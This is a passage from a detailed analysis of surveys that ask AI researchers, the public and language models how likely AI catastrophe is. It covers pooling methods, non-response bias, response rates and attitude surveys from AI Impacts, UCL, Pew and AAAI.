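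It is not known whether AI researchers would react as strongly. In a comment under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a member of the institute's staff said the size of the effect had surprised the team. They expected a smaller effect among the tournament's experts, who mostly had views on the subject already, and among superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities. As of September 2024, the institute had not tested either group. Even a much smaller effect would matter, because if the new format lowered researchers' answers 600-fold, a median of 5% would become 1 in 12,000.

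Katja Grace doubts that the survey's 5% comes from people rounding up a tiny number. Grace argues in the FAQ that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0% or 1% rather than 5%.

Rounding can't produce the survey's headline result. In the control group, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median would still be 10% even if every lower answer meant zero. In the general group, 47% gave at least 10%, so the median would stay at 5% or above as long as another 3% or so of respondents gave an answer between 5% and 10% and meant it literally.

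But rounding does not explain Karger's result either. The public's median for extinction from any cause was also 5%, and the same sample later gave 1 in 15 million. It seems more likely that many participants had no settled probability in mind and took one from the format. Grace's point about rounding addresses the charge that researchers misreport their beliefs, but not the possibility that some have no firm belief to report.

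Grace also replies that the respondents who had thought most about advanced AI had already had time to compare it with other rare dangers, yet their probabilities were no lower than everyone else's. This is only weak evidence that researchers' answers would stay about the same in a "1 in X" format, because people who are worried about AI may think about it more. Grace adds that the effect has been seen only once. A simple test would be to give a random half of the next survey's respondents the "1 in X" version.

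### Three averages of the same ten answers

Suppose ten researchers give these probabilities of an AI catastrophe: 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 76%. The median is 5%, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers. The mean is 16%, because the two highest answers make up almost three-quarters of the total. The real answers to the general extinction question have a median and mean close to these.

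Some forecasters prefer a third average, the geometric mean of odds. To calculate it:

1. Turn each probability *p* into odds, *p* / (1 − *p*). For example, 5% becomes 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053.
2. Multiply the ten odds together and take the tenth root.
3. Turn the resulting odds, *o*, back into a probability, *o* / (1 + *o*).

The 0% answer has odds of zero, so multiplying the ten odds together gives zero whatever the other nine researchers said. To avoid this, the analyst has to decide what small probability the zero stood for. If it meant 0.1%, the pooled odds are about 0.057, which is a probability of 5.4%, and if it meant 0.0001%, the probability is 2.8%. Making one answer a thousand times smaller roughly halves the result, while the median stays the same and the mean changes by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

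| Average | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | What does the middle respondent think? |
| Mean | 16% | How likely is the event if each respondent is equally likely to have the right probability? |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.4% or 2.8% | What is the compromise if a tenfold change in odds counts equally anywhere on the scale? |

The median suits a report on what researchers typically believe. The mean is more useful to someone planning for a disaster who doesn't know which respondents to trust, since the person who said 76% might be right. The geometric mean of odds reflects the difference between 1% and 0.01%, which the mean almost ignores. Adamczewski notes that this is an advantage only if extreme answers should be taken at face value. Grace suspects that many of the survey's 0% and 1% answers stand for tiny fractions of a percent. Replacing those answers with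 the fractions would hardly affect the median or mean, but it could change a geometric mean considerably.

### From individual answers to a forecast date

The published date for HLMI comes from fitting a gamma curve to each respondent's three answers and then averaging the curves. Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data to see how much the curve-fitting and the averaging each affect the date.

A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not three. Adamczewski found that badly fitting curves tended to match two of a respondent's answers and miss the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The fitting method allowed such errors because it penalizes a five-point miss near 99% no more than one near 50%, although the miss near 99% is a far bigger change in odds.

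Most of the original fits were acceptable, but more than 15% were extremely poor by this standard. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, and the pooled forecast hardly changed.

The method of pooling forecasts matters more. Suppose three people give a 5%, 10% and 90% chance of HLMI by 2040, and a 20%, 95% and 99% chance by 2100. The mean rises from 35% to 71%, while the median rises from 10% to 95%. The mean changes less because one confident person pulls it up for 2040 and one doubter pulls it down for 2100. Pooling by the median therefore produces a steeper curve, which stays low for longer and then reaches high probabilities sooner.

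Adamczewski used the median and also combined the answers about tasks and occupations, weighting them equally, reasoning that they describe nearly the same event.

| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Combined, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

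(The 2110 for occupations is Adamczewski's figure. Grace and colleagues published 2116.)

The 50% date in the combined forecast is 26 years later than the usual headline date. Nearly all of the difference comes from including the occupations question, because Adamczewski's curves and pooling method gave similar 50% dates to the original ones when applied to each question separately. But the combined forecast's 80% date is earlier than in either of the original forecasts. This must come mainly from using the median, because the mean of two curves always lies between them, so combining the questions could not produce an earlier date by itself.

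Adamczewski acknowledges that choosing the median is weakly justified, and rates confidence that it improves on the mean as "very low". The median's main advantage is that it gives the same curve whether the analyst pools probabilities at each date or dates at each probability. With the mean, the two methods give very different curves. Grace and colleagues recorded answers such as "never" as 100 million years, so the mean of the raw 50% dates for occupations is about 784,000 years away, while the median is 70 years away. The geometric mean of odds doesn't work either, because many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%.

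Adamczewski recommends reporting two points instead of one: about a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Individual answers still vary widely around these figures. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. Some of this spread is real disagreement, and some is an artifact of combining answers about tasks with answers about occupations, and answers given as years with answers given as probabilities.

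## Who is asked and who replies

When Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely an AI catastrophe is, the median answer was either 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The median can vary much more depending on which group is asked, and non-response bias can distort it within any group.

### Conference authors and summit attendees

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed the people they had invited, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety and existential risk. The published results cover the 59 people who agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The closest match to this question in the 2023 survey of conference authors is the version of the extinction question with a 100-year deadline.

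| | Conference authors | Summit attendees |
|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2023 | February 2026 |
| Answers | 655 | 59 |
| Cause of the catastrophe | Future AI advances | Any |
| Deadline | Within 100 years | Before 2100 |
| Median | 5% | 25% |
| Mean | 14.4% | 34.1% |

The summit's median is five times as high, but the two groups were chosen differently, so this doesn't show that researchers became five times as worried in just over two years. The conference authors were on the list because they had published a paper on some AI topic, such as image recognition or game theory. The summit invited people because they work on existential risk, and someone who thinks the risk is negligible is unlikely to spend a career trying to reduce it. The lowest answer at the summit was 5%, the same as the conference authors' median.

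The questions differed too. The summit's question covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment, including nuclear war and pandemics, which should have raised attendees' estimates. But the conference authors' question ran until 2123, and the extra time for a catastrophe should have raised theirs. Attendees also read "disempowerment" in different ways. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought disempowerment might not make the future bad.

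Some of the gap may still be a real change of opinion, since AI systems improved a lot between the two surveys. But the people, the question and the date all changed, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Measuring a change over time requires asking the same kind of people the same question. AI Impacts did this in 2022 and 2023, and the answers to the extinction questions barely changed.

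Interest in the subject seems to matter less when the question and date stay the same. In 2023, the median was 9% among authors who had thought a lot about it and 5% among those who had thought a little, a much smaller gap than the one between conference authors and summit attendees. But attendees have also built careers around the risk, and many know each other and read the same arguments. One critic of the summit survey guessed that the people invited represent perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

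Audiences also select themselves. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, at a public event at Harvard, the median answer to an adapted version of the 2023 question fell in the 40–60% band.

### Objections to the 2023 survey

Conference authors represent the whole field better, because they didn't need an interest in AI risk to be invited. But 85% of those with working addresses did not take part, and critics have argued that the survey put off researchers who don't take extinction seriously.

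Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take the survey after reading the questions. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts. He thought that almost any answers to such questions could be used to support alarming conclusions.

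The point about HLMI is fair for the question that divides 100% among five outcomes, but the three extinction questions don't assume HLMI will exist. A researcher who thinks HLMI is impossible, and sees no other way for AI to end humanity, could answer 0%. Those questions still produced medians of 5% or 10%, so the assumption can't explain the high numbers. Dietterich's broader complaint, that asking about extinction at all promotes the idea, is harder to test. Every version of the question mentions extinction, so comparing the versions can't show how the mention affects the answers.

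Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that it invited speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen, and that this distracts from more urgent problems. The sample therefore includes at least some people who dislike the questions.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she doesn't usually answer e-mails from strangers asking for more work. She suspected that the people who do are often more junior, or keen to have their voices heard. She also criticised the sampling frame for leaving out the main conferences on AI ethics, FAccT and AIES. People who publish only at those conferences were never invited, so a higher response rate would not fix that gap.

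Other critics pointed to the survey's links with effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Grace told Scientific American that this criticism was probably hard to head off, but mentioned having written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction. Grace also said beliefs within AI Impacts vary more than people think.

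Similar objections came up a decade earlier. One researcher refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's survey, calling it "such a biased questionnaire" that ignored the failure of all work in AI. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports that the two philosophers then picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal e-mail to reply. Three did, and all three expected HLMI earlier than the average for their group. Critics would have predicted the opposite, but three replies are too few to settle anything, and the other 25 people still did not reply.

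### What Grace's replies rule out

In the October 2025 FAQ from AI Impacts, Grace answered the main criticisms. Several of the replies are strong, but each addresses only part of the problem.

Grace defends the 15% response rate as normal for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but suggested that about 10% is typical for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A University College London survey that recruited AI researchers in a similar way got 4%. These comparisons show that the organisers recruited competently, but not that the people who replied are typical, since a sample can be biased even when the response rate is normal. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) noted that some leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60% for this reason.

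The neutral invitation is better evidence, because people who read only the e-mail could not decide whether to take part based on their views on extinction. But some recipients would have recognised the survey, since the 2016 wave attracted a lot of attention. Grace accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, and says a few wrote in to check that their colleagues had received invitations.

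Safety specialists could have affected the result only to a limited extent. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and that group should include nearly all the safety specialists. In the full sample, 57.8% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Even if everyone in the 10.3% did so, the share among the remaining respondents would still be 53%.

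Sceptics could also have opened the survey, seen what it was about and left. Grace and colleagues found that 492 of the 3,270 people who opened it answered nothing. These people could see at most three pages of questions before having to answer one, and only the third page mentioned extinction. In the most extreme case, where all 492 left because they thought the risk was below 5%, adding them to the 2,704 people who answered the five-outcome question would lower the share giving at least 5% from 57.8% to 49%. The real effect must be smaller, because many of the 492 probably left before the third page or for unrelated reasons.

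About 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, so large numbers of sceptics can't have quit when they reached the extinction questions. This argument doesn't work for the 2022 survey, which only 73% finished. Grace also takes the low dropout rate in 2023 as a sign that few people declined to take part because they expected such questions. This inference is weaker, because someone ten minutes into a paid survey has a reason to finish it even if the questions are annoying.

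Grace's best reply is that the median was 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the subject, meaning it had come up in conversation a few times at most. People who have barely considered a risk are unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey to publicise it, so campaigners cannot be the source of that median.

This doesn't rule out every kind of bias. People who feel vaguely uneasy about AI but haven't thought much about it might find a survey on its future slightly more appealing. Confident sceptics might also stay away, as Dietterich did, and a comparison among people who replied would not reveal their absence. The result also shows that many respondents had thought little about the subject. Dietterich doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who defended the survey in the comments under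 Grace's post, agrees that typical machine learning researchers have not thought very seriously about AI's impacts. Christiano considers this a much bigger problem for interpreting the results than non-response.

In 2024, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could quickly explain why they didn't want to take part. Of tens of thousands of people, 12 replied. Two gave reasons related to the survey's likely effects, such as helping people who want to slow AI down. Grace suggests that such motives could account for about 10% of non-respondents, but thinks even that is unlikely. If 10% of non-respondents had such motives in 2023, and all of them would have given extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 57.8% to about 53%. This assumes that the remaining non-respondents think like the survey's respondents.

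### How large the bias would have to be

A survey with a low response rate can overstate concern about AI if worried researchers are more likely to reply. Suppose a survey invites 2,200 researchers, and 400 of them think there is at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe. If 30% of these worried researchers reply, but only 10% of the other 1,800 do, the survey gets 120 worried respondents and 180 unworried ones. It would report that 40% of researchers are worried, when the true figure is about 18%.

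If a share *s* of respondents are worried, and worried people are *r* times as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share is *s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)). The table applies this formula to the 57.8% of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and to 40%, roughly the share who gave them at least a 10% chance in several versions of the question.

| How likely worried people are to reply, compared with others | True share giving at least 5% | True share giving at least 10% |
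|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds as likely | 67% | 50% |
| Equally likely | 58% | 40% |
| 1.4 times as likely | 49% | 32% |
| Twice as likely | 41% | 25% |
| Three times as likely | 31% | 18% |

Christiano made a similar estimate in January 2024, saying that a threefold difference would make the true share about 20% instead of 40%.

The claim that most researchers give extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance is fairly sensitive to differences in response rates. If researchers who give at least 5% were about 1.4 times as likely to reply as the others (0.578 / 0.422), their true share would be half, and any higher ratio would put the median below 5%. The claim that a substantial minority gives at least a 10% chance is much less sensitive. Even if those researchers were three times as likely to reply as the others, they would still make up almost one in five.

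Christiano doubts that the ratio is anywhere near three, because the invitation offered no obvious way for views about risk to have such a large effect. Workload, seniority, the offer of $50 and many other things also influence whether a person answers an e-mail. They can't all have very large effects on the same decision, so one loosely related opinion is unlikely to double or triple the response rate. Response rates differed between demographic groups by at most about 1.5-fold, and Christiano expects opinion to have no larger an effect. On this view, a reported 40% could really be anything from 30% to 50%.

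That is a reasonable guess, but a 1.5-fold difference would still reverse the majority. The difference could also go the other way if worried researchers were busier or more reluctant to reply.

Persuading more of the reluctant people to answer would provide better evidence. The commenter who raised the medical journals proposed inviting 4,000 randomly chosen researchers and offering them $100 each. Grace replied that the team had already tried $100 and that it had, if anything, lowered the response rate. The FAQ nevertheless suggests paying some people much more than $50 in future to estimate the bias. If the extra money brought in more people and the added answers matched everyone else's, that would be good evidence that reluctance to reply has little to do with views on risk.

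### Groups that replied less often

Non-respondents' opinions are unknown, but some facts about them are public. Grace and colleagues looked up random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and compared the two groups by gender, region, career stage, citations and type of employer.

The biggest difference between respondents and non-respondents was in employment. The share working in industry was only 61% as large among respondents. This probably had little effect on the main result, because industry and academic respondents both gave a median 5% chance of extinction. That assumes the industry researchers who replied think like those who did not.

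Women's share of respondents was 66% of their share of non-respondents, and they generally expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Around one in ten of the researchers were women, which limits how much their underrepresentation could skew the results. For example, if women make up 10% of researchers but 6.6% of respondents, and their average estimate is ten percentage points below men's, correcting the imbalance would lower the overall mean by about a third of a percentage point.

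Researchers in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than others, and their median probability of extinction was 10%. Correcting for the lower response rate would make the survey's forecast slightly sooner and more worrying, the opposite of what critics suspect.

Mitchell was right that senior researchers were less likely to reply. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the average rate. But the highly cited researchers who did reply gave much the same answers about extremely bad outcomes as other respondents.

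These checks make it unlikely that an imbalance in gender, region or seniority produced the main results. They are less informative about whether researchers' views on AI affected their decision to reply, because two professors of the same age, country and citation count can disagree completely about extinction.

The survey also provides little information about the views of staff at frontier companies. These companies keep much of their research private, so many of the people who build their models may not have been on the list of authors. Those who were on it may have hesitated to reply because of confidentiality agreements, especially if their forecasts drew on unreleased systems. The organisers promised to anonymise the results, but that would not release anyone from such an agreement. The survey's industry category combines these companies with many others, so its 5% median is not a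 reliable estimate of opinion at OpenAI or Anthropic.

Smaller surveys have the same difficulties and less data for checking how serious they are. Field estimated a response rate of about 10%, but could calculate it only for people who had heard about the survey by e-mail. Field warned that experts already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond, and reduced the problem by reporting results separately for academics, industry staff and safety researchers. This stops one group from dominating the average, but it can't correct for differences within each group between those who replied and those who didn't.

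### The same question put to 241 language models

In November 2026, Kauk published the results of a survey of 241 large language models from 33 developers. The response rate was nearly 100%. The survey used the general extinction question from 2023 word for word. Each response included a probability, a short explanation, and the most likely cause from a list of four. Kauk repeated every query five times and averaged the results.

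The median was 10.0% and the mean 10.2%. The middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. Loss of control over AI was the most likely cause in 88% of the models' answers.

Kauk says the 241 estimates are unlikely to be independent judgments and probably echo the models' training data, including published polls of experts. About 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Developers' choices in training the models how to respond may have narrowed the range of answers further. The average is therefore probably less precise than it would be if the estimates were independent. Kauk warns that AI systems may give people the impression of a consensus on AI risk that does not exist among humans.

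More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher probabilities. A typical model gave 7.0% at the lowest prices and 13.2% at the highest. Kauk considers it possible that the most capable models base their answers partly on knowledge of their own abilities, but the study does not show this. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, but their estimates varied less from model to model, which could be because they share more training data.

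Shared errors reduce the value of a large sample. If *n* estimates have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, the standard formula gives their average the same precision as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent estimates. The average from 241 models is therefore only as precise as that of about two independent estimates if the correlation is 0.5, and about ten if it is 0.1. Nobody can measure the real correlation, because that would require knowing the true risk.

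The formula applies to people too. The researchers' answers varied five times as much as the models', so they were not all repeating one number. But the researchers read many of the same papers and news reports, and some will have seen the results of earlier surveys. If their errors had a correlation of only 0.05, their 1,321 answers would be as informative about the actual risk as roughly 20 independent estimates.

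## Attitude surveys that do not ask for probabilities

In attitude surveys, AI researchers can say what they worry about most and what they hope AI will do, which a probability of extinction does not show. They can tick items on a list, rate how far they agree with a statement or answer in their own words. Survey teams can ask the public many of the same questions.

The largest attitude survey of AI researchers comes from University College London (UCL). *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025) gave the first results, and *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers about risk. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities of extinction, as AI Impacts does, because this treats researchers as experts on the future and reveals little about how much they disagree. The second objection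 is too strong, since answers to AI Impacts' extinction questions varied widely. But a respondent who thought extinction was the wrong thing to ask about could not say so with a percentage.

### Who answered the UCL survey

The UCL team took its names from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. It collected 43,325 papers from 2020 to early 2024 in the categories for AI, machine learning, computer vision and language processing. These papers had 165,226 authors, and the team invited a random sample of 99,516. The list is broader than AI Impacts' list of conference authors because it includes social scientists who study AI's effects and people who only apply AI in another science.

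The survey was open for about a month in June and July 2024, in English only. The team sent two reminders and offered no payment. Of those invited, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The team analysed 4,260 responses, keeping only completed surveys from people who had ticked "yes" on the consent form.

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. They used answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. The response rate for AI Impacts' 2023 survey was 15%, more than three times as high. The larger sample therefore does not reduce the risk of non-response bias.

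About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, 71% had a PhD and 81% were men. They worked in 92 countries, led by the United States (25%), the United Kingdom (11%) and China (8%). Only 23% worked in industry or government, so the survey is weak evidence of what people at frontier companies think.

### Benefits, harms and the balance between them

In the survey covered by Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, 54% of respondents said AI has more benefits than risks, 33% said the two are about equal and 9% said the risks are greater. They responded before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before giving an answer.

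When respondents chose from a list of possible benefits, 75% picked better access to education, 72% making jobs easier and 57% better access to healthcare. Fewer than 1% said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% in a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics.

The two groups were much closer on harms. Both had the same top three: misinformation (77% of researchers), use of personal data without consent (65%) and cybercrime (59%). O'Donovan and colleagues warn against reading the comparison too precisely, because the researchers came from all over the world and the public sample was British. However, they found no large differences between researchers in the UK and those elsewhere.

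The 33% who said that benefits and risks are about equal could include both people who expect AI to change little and people who expect it to do great good and great harm. Luye Bao and colleagues separated these views in a survey of 2,352 AI scientists published in 2025, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise. Bao's team asked about risks and benefits and used a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers.

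| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists in Bao's survey saw both high risks and high benefits, and was twice the size of the group that was simply positive. AI Impacts found the same mixture of hope and worry using probabilities, so the finding does not depend on whether a survey asks for them. However, the response rate in Bao's survey was only 8%.

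The UCL survey also covered topics where probability estimates would not be useful. Two-thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects. Only a quarter thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. A majority thought the technology industry has too much influence over research priorities.

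### Why 3% and 5% are compatible

The survey's best-known result comes from the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team received 3,718 answers and sorted them by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth with 3.4%, or about 126 people.

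Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, described the results in an article for RAI UK. Its headline contains the question of whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat of AI and the answer "Our survey suggests not". The survey does not support that answer, because people can be concerned about a threat without naming it as their greatest worry. For example, 65% of respondents ticked the use of personal data without consent as a possible harm, but only 4.0% named privacy as their greatest worry.

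Each share also depends on how finely the team divided the answers. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk. One answer under "disempowerment" described humans eventually losing power as AI systems become more capable, which is close to the outcome in AI Impacts' extinction questions. All five categories add up to 12%, but the share of answers about catastrophe is lower, because some answers fall into more than one category and many describe no catastrophe. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so worry about how people use AI was much more common, whether existential risk is counted alone or with the other four categories.

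The 3% doesn't conflict with the 5% median in AI Impacts' survey, because one question asks people to pick their top worry and the other asks how likely they think an event is. Two imaginary groups of 100 researchers show how far apart the answers can be:

- In the first group, everyone gives extinction a 5% chance and worries most about misinformation, which they consider almost certain. The median probability is 5%, and nobody names extinction as their greatest worry.
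- In the second group, 97 people give extinction no chance at all and three give it 90%. The median probability is 0%, and 3% name extinction as their greatest worry.

AI Impacts' respondents were like the first group in that false information was their most common serious concern.

The two results are still odd together. With about eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 400 million lives, which is far worse than most of the harms that ranked higher on the UCL list. Someone who worried in proportion to expected deaths would put extinction first. Perhaps most researchers worry more about harms that are likely, close or already happening, or perhaps many who write "5%" don't believe it firmly enough for it to affect what they worry about. The surveys also reached different people, so comparing them can't test either explanation.

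| Public claim | UCL's 3% | AI Impacts' 5% median |
|---|---|---|
| Few AI researchers name extinction as their greatest worry about AI | Supports it | Not relevant |
| The typical AI researcher thinks an existential catastrophe is unlikely but possible | Not relevant | Supports it |
| AI researchers are not concerned about existential risk | Does not support it | Evidence against it |
| Most AI researchers worry about extinction above all | Evidence against it | Does not support it |

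People's worries about AI vary somewhat with what they expect from it. About 51% of UCL respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. AGI loosely means AI that can match people at most tasks, but the survey did not define it. Only 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the greatest worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second.

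### American experts and the American public

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, compared experts and the public more directly by surveying both in the US between August and October 2024. Its 2025 report, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, covers 1,013 experts and 5,410 US adults.

| | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
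| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Little or no confidence that US companies will use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

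As in the UCL survey, experts were far more hopeful than the public but about equally worried about misinformation. About six in ten adults and 56% of experts also worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Experts can evidently be enthusiastic about AI without having much trust in the people who develop or regulate it.

Pew defined experts broadly. Its researchers listed authors and speakers from 21 conferences and found e-mail addresses for 7,933 people who seemed to live in the United States. The conferences included NeurIPS, business events such as the AI & Big Data Expo, and both ethics conferences that Margaret Mitchell criticised AI Impacts for leaving out. Very few people answered the early invitations. The team waited for the academic year to begin, rewrote the invitation and tested a $25 gift card, which it then offered to everyone.

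Pew's results for the public are easier to generalise than its results for AI experts. Only 3% of the people Pew originally approached ended up in the public survey, after refusals to join its panel and later dropouts. But the make-up of the US population is known, so Pew could give more weight to underrepresented groups. Pew explains that no comparable population figures exist for AI experts, so the expert results describe only those who replied.

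The mix of experts matters because their views differed by gender and employer. Among the men, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. The overall figure was 56%, which implies that women made up about a quarter of the sample. If they had made up a tenth, roughly their share of the conference authors AI Impacts contacted, the overall figure would have been about 60%, a small change next to the 39-point gap between experts and the public. Among university experts, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would act responsibly, compared with 39% of experts who worked for a company.

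Pew asked about AI's effect on the country over only the next 20 years, to 2044, which is three years before AI Impacts' 50% date for HLMI. The 56% of experts who expected a positive effect could therefore include some who fear what AI will do after that.

### What AAAI members said about general AI

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Twenty-four experienced researchers, led by AAAI's president at the time, Francesca Rossi of IBM, wrote the report, which covers 17 topics. Of the 475 survey respondents, about 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. Around a fifth were students, and 53% were in North America.

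The most widely quoted result is that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Scaling means using more data, more computing power and larger models. The result doesn't show when respondents expected AGI or whether they thought it would be dangerous. Someone who thinks AGI needs one more breakthrough might expect that breakthrough next year. The answers also date from early 2025 at the latest, and respondents may have disagreed about whether reasoning models, which were new at the time, counted as a current approach. They may also have had different definitions of AGI. Rossi told Brodsky, in *Beyond big models*, that "different people mean different things when they talk about AGI".

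In other answers, respondents supported research but wanted limits on it. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place, while 82% wanted any AGI developed by private companies to be under public control. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite the finding that 77% would prioritize AI systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" over pursuing AGI directly. We learn little from this last question, because hardly anyone would argue for an unacceptable level of risk, and each respondent could decide what "acceptable" meant.

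Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about, so many of the percentages describe only people interested in the topic. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning. Of these, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. They made up about 34% of all 475 respondents, and the views of those who skipped the questions are unknown. But The Decoder reported that over 60% of researchers held this view about symbolic techniques, and called it a strong consensus.

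The same problem affects the questions on ethics and safety. Results such as 58.75%, 49.38% and 71.88% correspond to 94, 79 and 115 people out of 160, so it seems that only about a third of respondents answered these questions. Of this group, 75% named misinformation as a pressing ethical challenge, ahead of privacy and responsibility. About 56% thought that researchers who study present harms and those who study long-term risks should coordinate more. People who chose these questions probably care more about safety than those who didn't, so the figures likely overstate the whole membership's interest in it.

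### What agreement leaves out

Two older surveys used similar methods. The 2019 survey of 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors also covered trust and governance, and 31% said they would resign, or threaten to, if their employer decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. *Survey of NLP Researchers* reports a 2022 survey of 480 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), which deals with human language. About 36% agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Respondents also guessed how their colleagues would answer. They expected 47% to agree that scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in their field, but only 17% did. The later AAAI survey found similar doubts about scaling in a wider group of researchers, although it asked about AGI instead of language problems.

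In the guessing exercise, researchers greatly overestimated how common faith in scaling was among their colleagues, which a probability survey would have missed. Such mistakes can affect which projects people choose and which opinions they are willing to express.

Agreement questions are quick to answer and don't require people to invent a number for an event they have never tried to quantify. They also avoid the large differences between answers given as percentages and as "1 in X". Polling organisations already use them with the public, so researchers can copy the wording and compare their results with the public's, as the UCL team did.

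People with very different beliefs can give the same answer to a question that doesn't ask for a probability. A researcher who puts the chance of a nuclear-scale catastrophe at 2% and one who puts it at 60% could both call it "plausible". They may also have different events in mind. Some comments on the 2022 survey suggested that respondents were thinking of a faulty system launching weapons, which could happen with AI no more capable than what existed then.

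Results from surveys that do not ask for probabilities are easy to exaggerate. IT-Online reported that more than a third of experts "believe that AI will cause a nuclear-level catastrophe within this century". The respondents had agreed only that AI could plausibly cause one. A researcher who agreed but gave such a catastrophe a 2% chance would therefore be reported as expecting it.

Questions about the balance of benefits and risks do not measure how severe respondents think the outcomes would be, or how likely. One respondent might expect slightly better software and a few more scams, while another might expect cures for most diseases and a 10% chance of extinction. Both could say that AI has more benefits than risks, which would place them in the same 54% of the UCL survey. A follow-up question could distinguish them by asking for the worst outcome each considers realistic and how likely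 it is.

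## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels, and their accuracy

Most survey respondents spend a minute or two on each question. Participants in a forecasting tournament or an expert panel may spend hours on one, writing down their reasons, reading other people's and revising their estimates. Once some outcomes are known, the organisers can score the forecasts and see whether the people who worry most about AI predict its development better or worse than others do.

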